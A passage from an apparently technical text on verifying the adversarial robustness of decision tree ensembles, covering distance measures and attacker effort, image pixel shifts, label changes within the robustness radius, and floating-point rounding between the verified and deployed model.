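### Distance, cost and human perception

A minimal distance measures an attacker's effort only if the distance reflects how hard the changes are to make. Weights on individual features help, but they can't capture every case, because two changes may take less effort together than separately if one action produces both.

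Gerlach and colleagues number the categories of each feature, so a change from the first category to the third counts as twice as large as a change from the first to the second, even if the order is arbitrary. Using a separate yes-or-no feature for each category avoids this.

For images, distances between pixel values are a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but a pixel at the edge of a black shape on a white background can change from 0 to 1, the largest possible L-infinity distance. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that their trees for telling speed-limit signs from roadworks signs depend on just a few pixels. They expect that shifting the images by several pixels would ruin the models' performance, despite low robust test errors. We can check such shifts exactly by running the model on every shifted image, since shifts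 of up to three pixels in each direction give only 49 versions.

The correct label can also change within the radius, so an adversarial example is not always a mistake. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* examines 258 violations of robustness around 2,200 test inputs for one model. In 35 cases, training inputs within the same radius had different labels, so a change in the prediction was to be expected. In 137 cases, the nearby training inputs all had the same label, and in the other 86 there was too little data to judge. Some of the violations may be false alarms, because the tool that found them uses the clique method of Chen and colleagues. Comparing minimal distances with the labels of nearby training inputs is an easy way to find the cases worth investigating.

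### The verified model and the deployed one

Proofs usually treat a tree ensemble's score as an exact sum, but software rounds as it adds the trees' outputs, so a score very close to the decision threshold can end up on the other side. Solvers also have numerical tolerances. In the intrusion study, some of the evasions the solver reported failed when the researcher ran them through the real model, and he counted those flows as undecided.

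Running the deployed model on the altered input is enough to confirm an adversarial example. A certificate can account for rounding by requiring the worst-case margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, rather than zero. For example, if a model adds the outputs of 1,000 trees as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and each output is at most 0.1 in absolute value, the standard bound on the rounding error is about 0.006. This is the product of the number of additions (999), the relative rounding error (about 0.00000006) and the sum of the absolute outputs (at most 100). A certificate that the exact margin stays above 0.006 therefore also covers the rounded sum. The verifier must use the same stored thresholds and leaf values as the deployed model, and any rounding of the features before they reach the trees needs a separate allowance.
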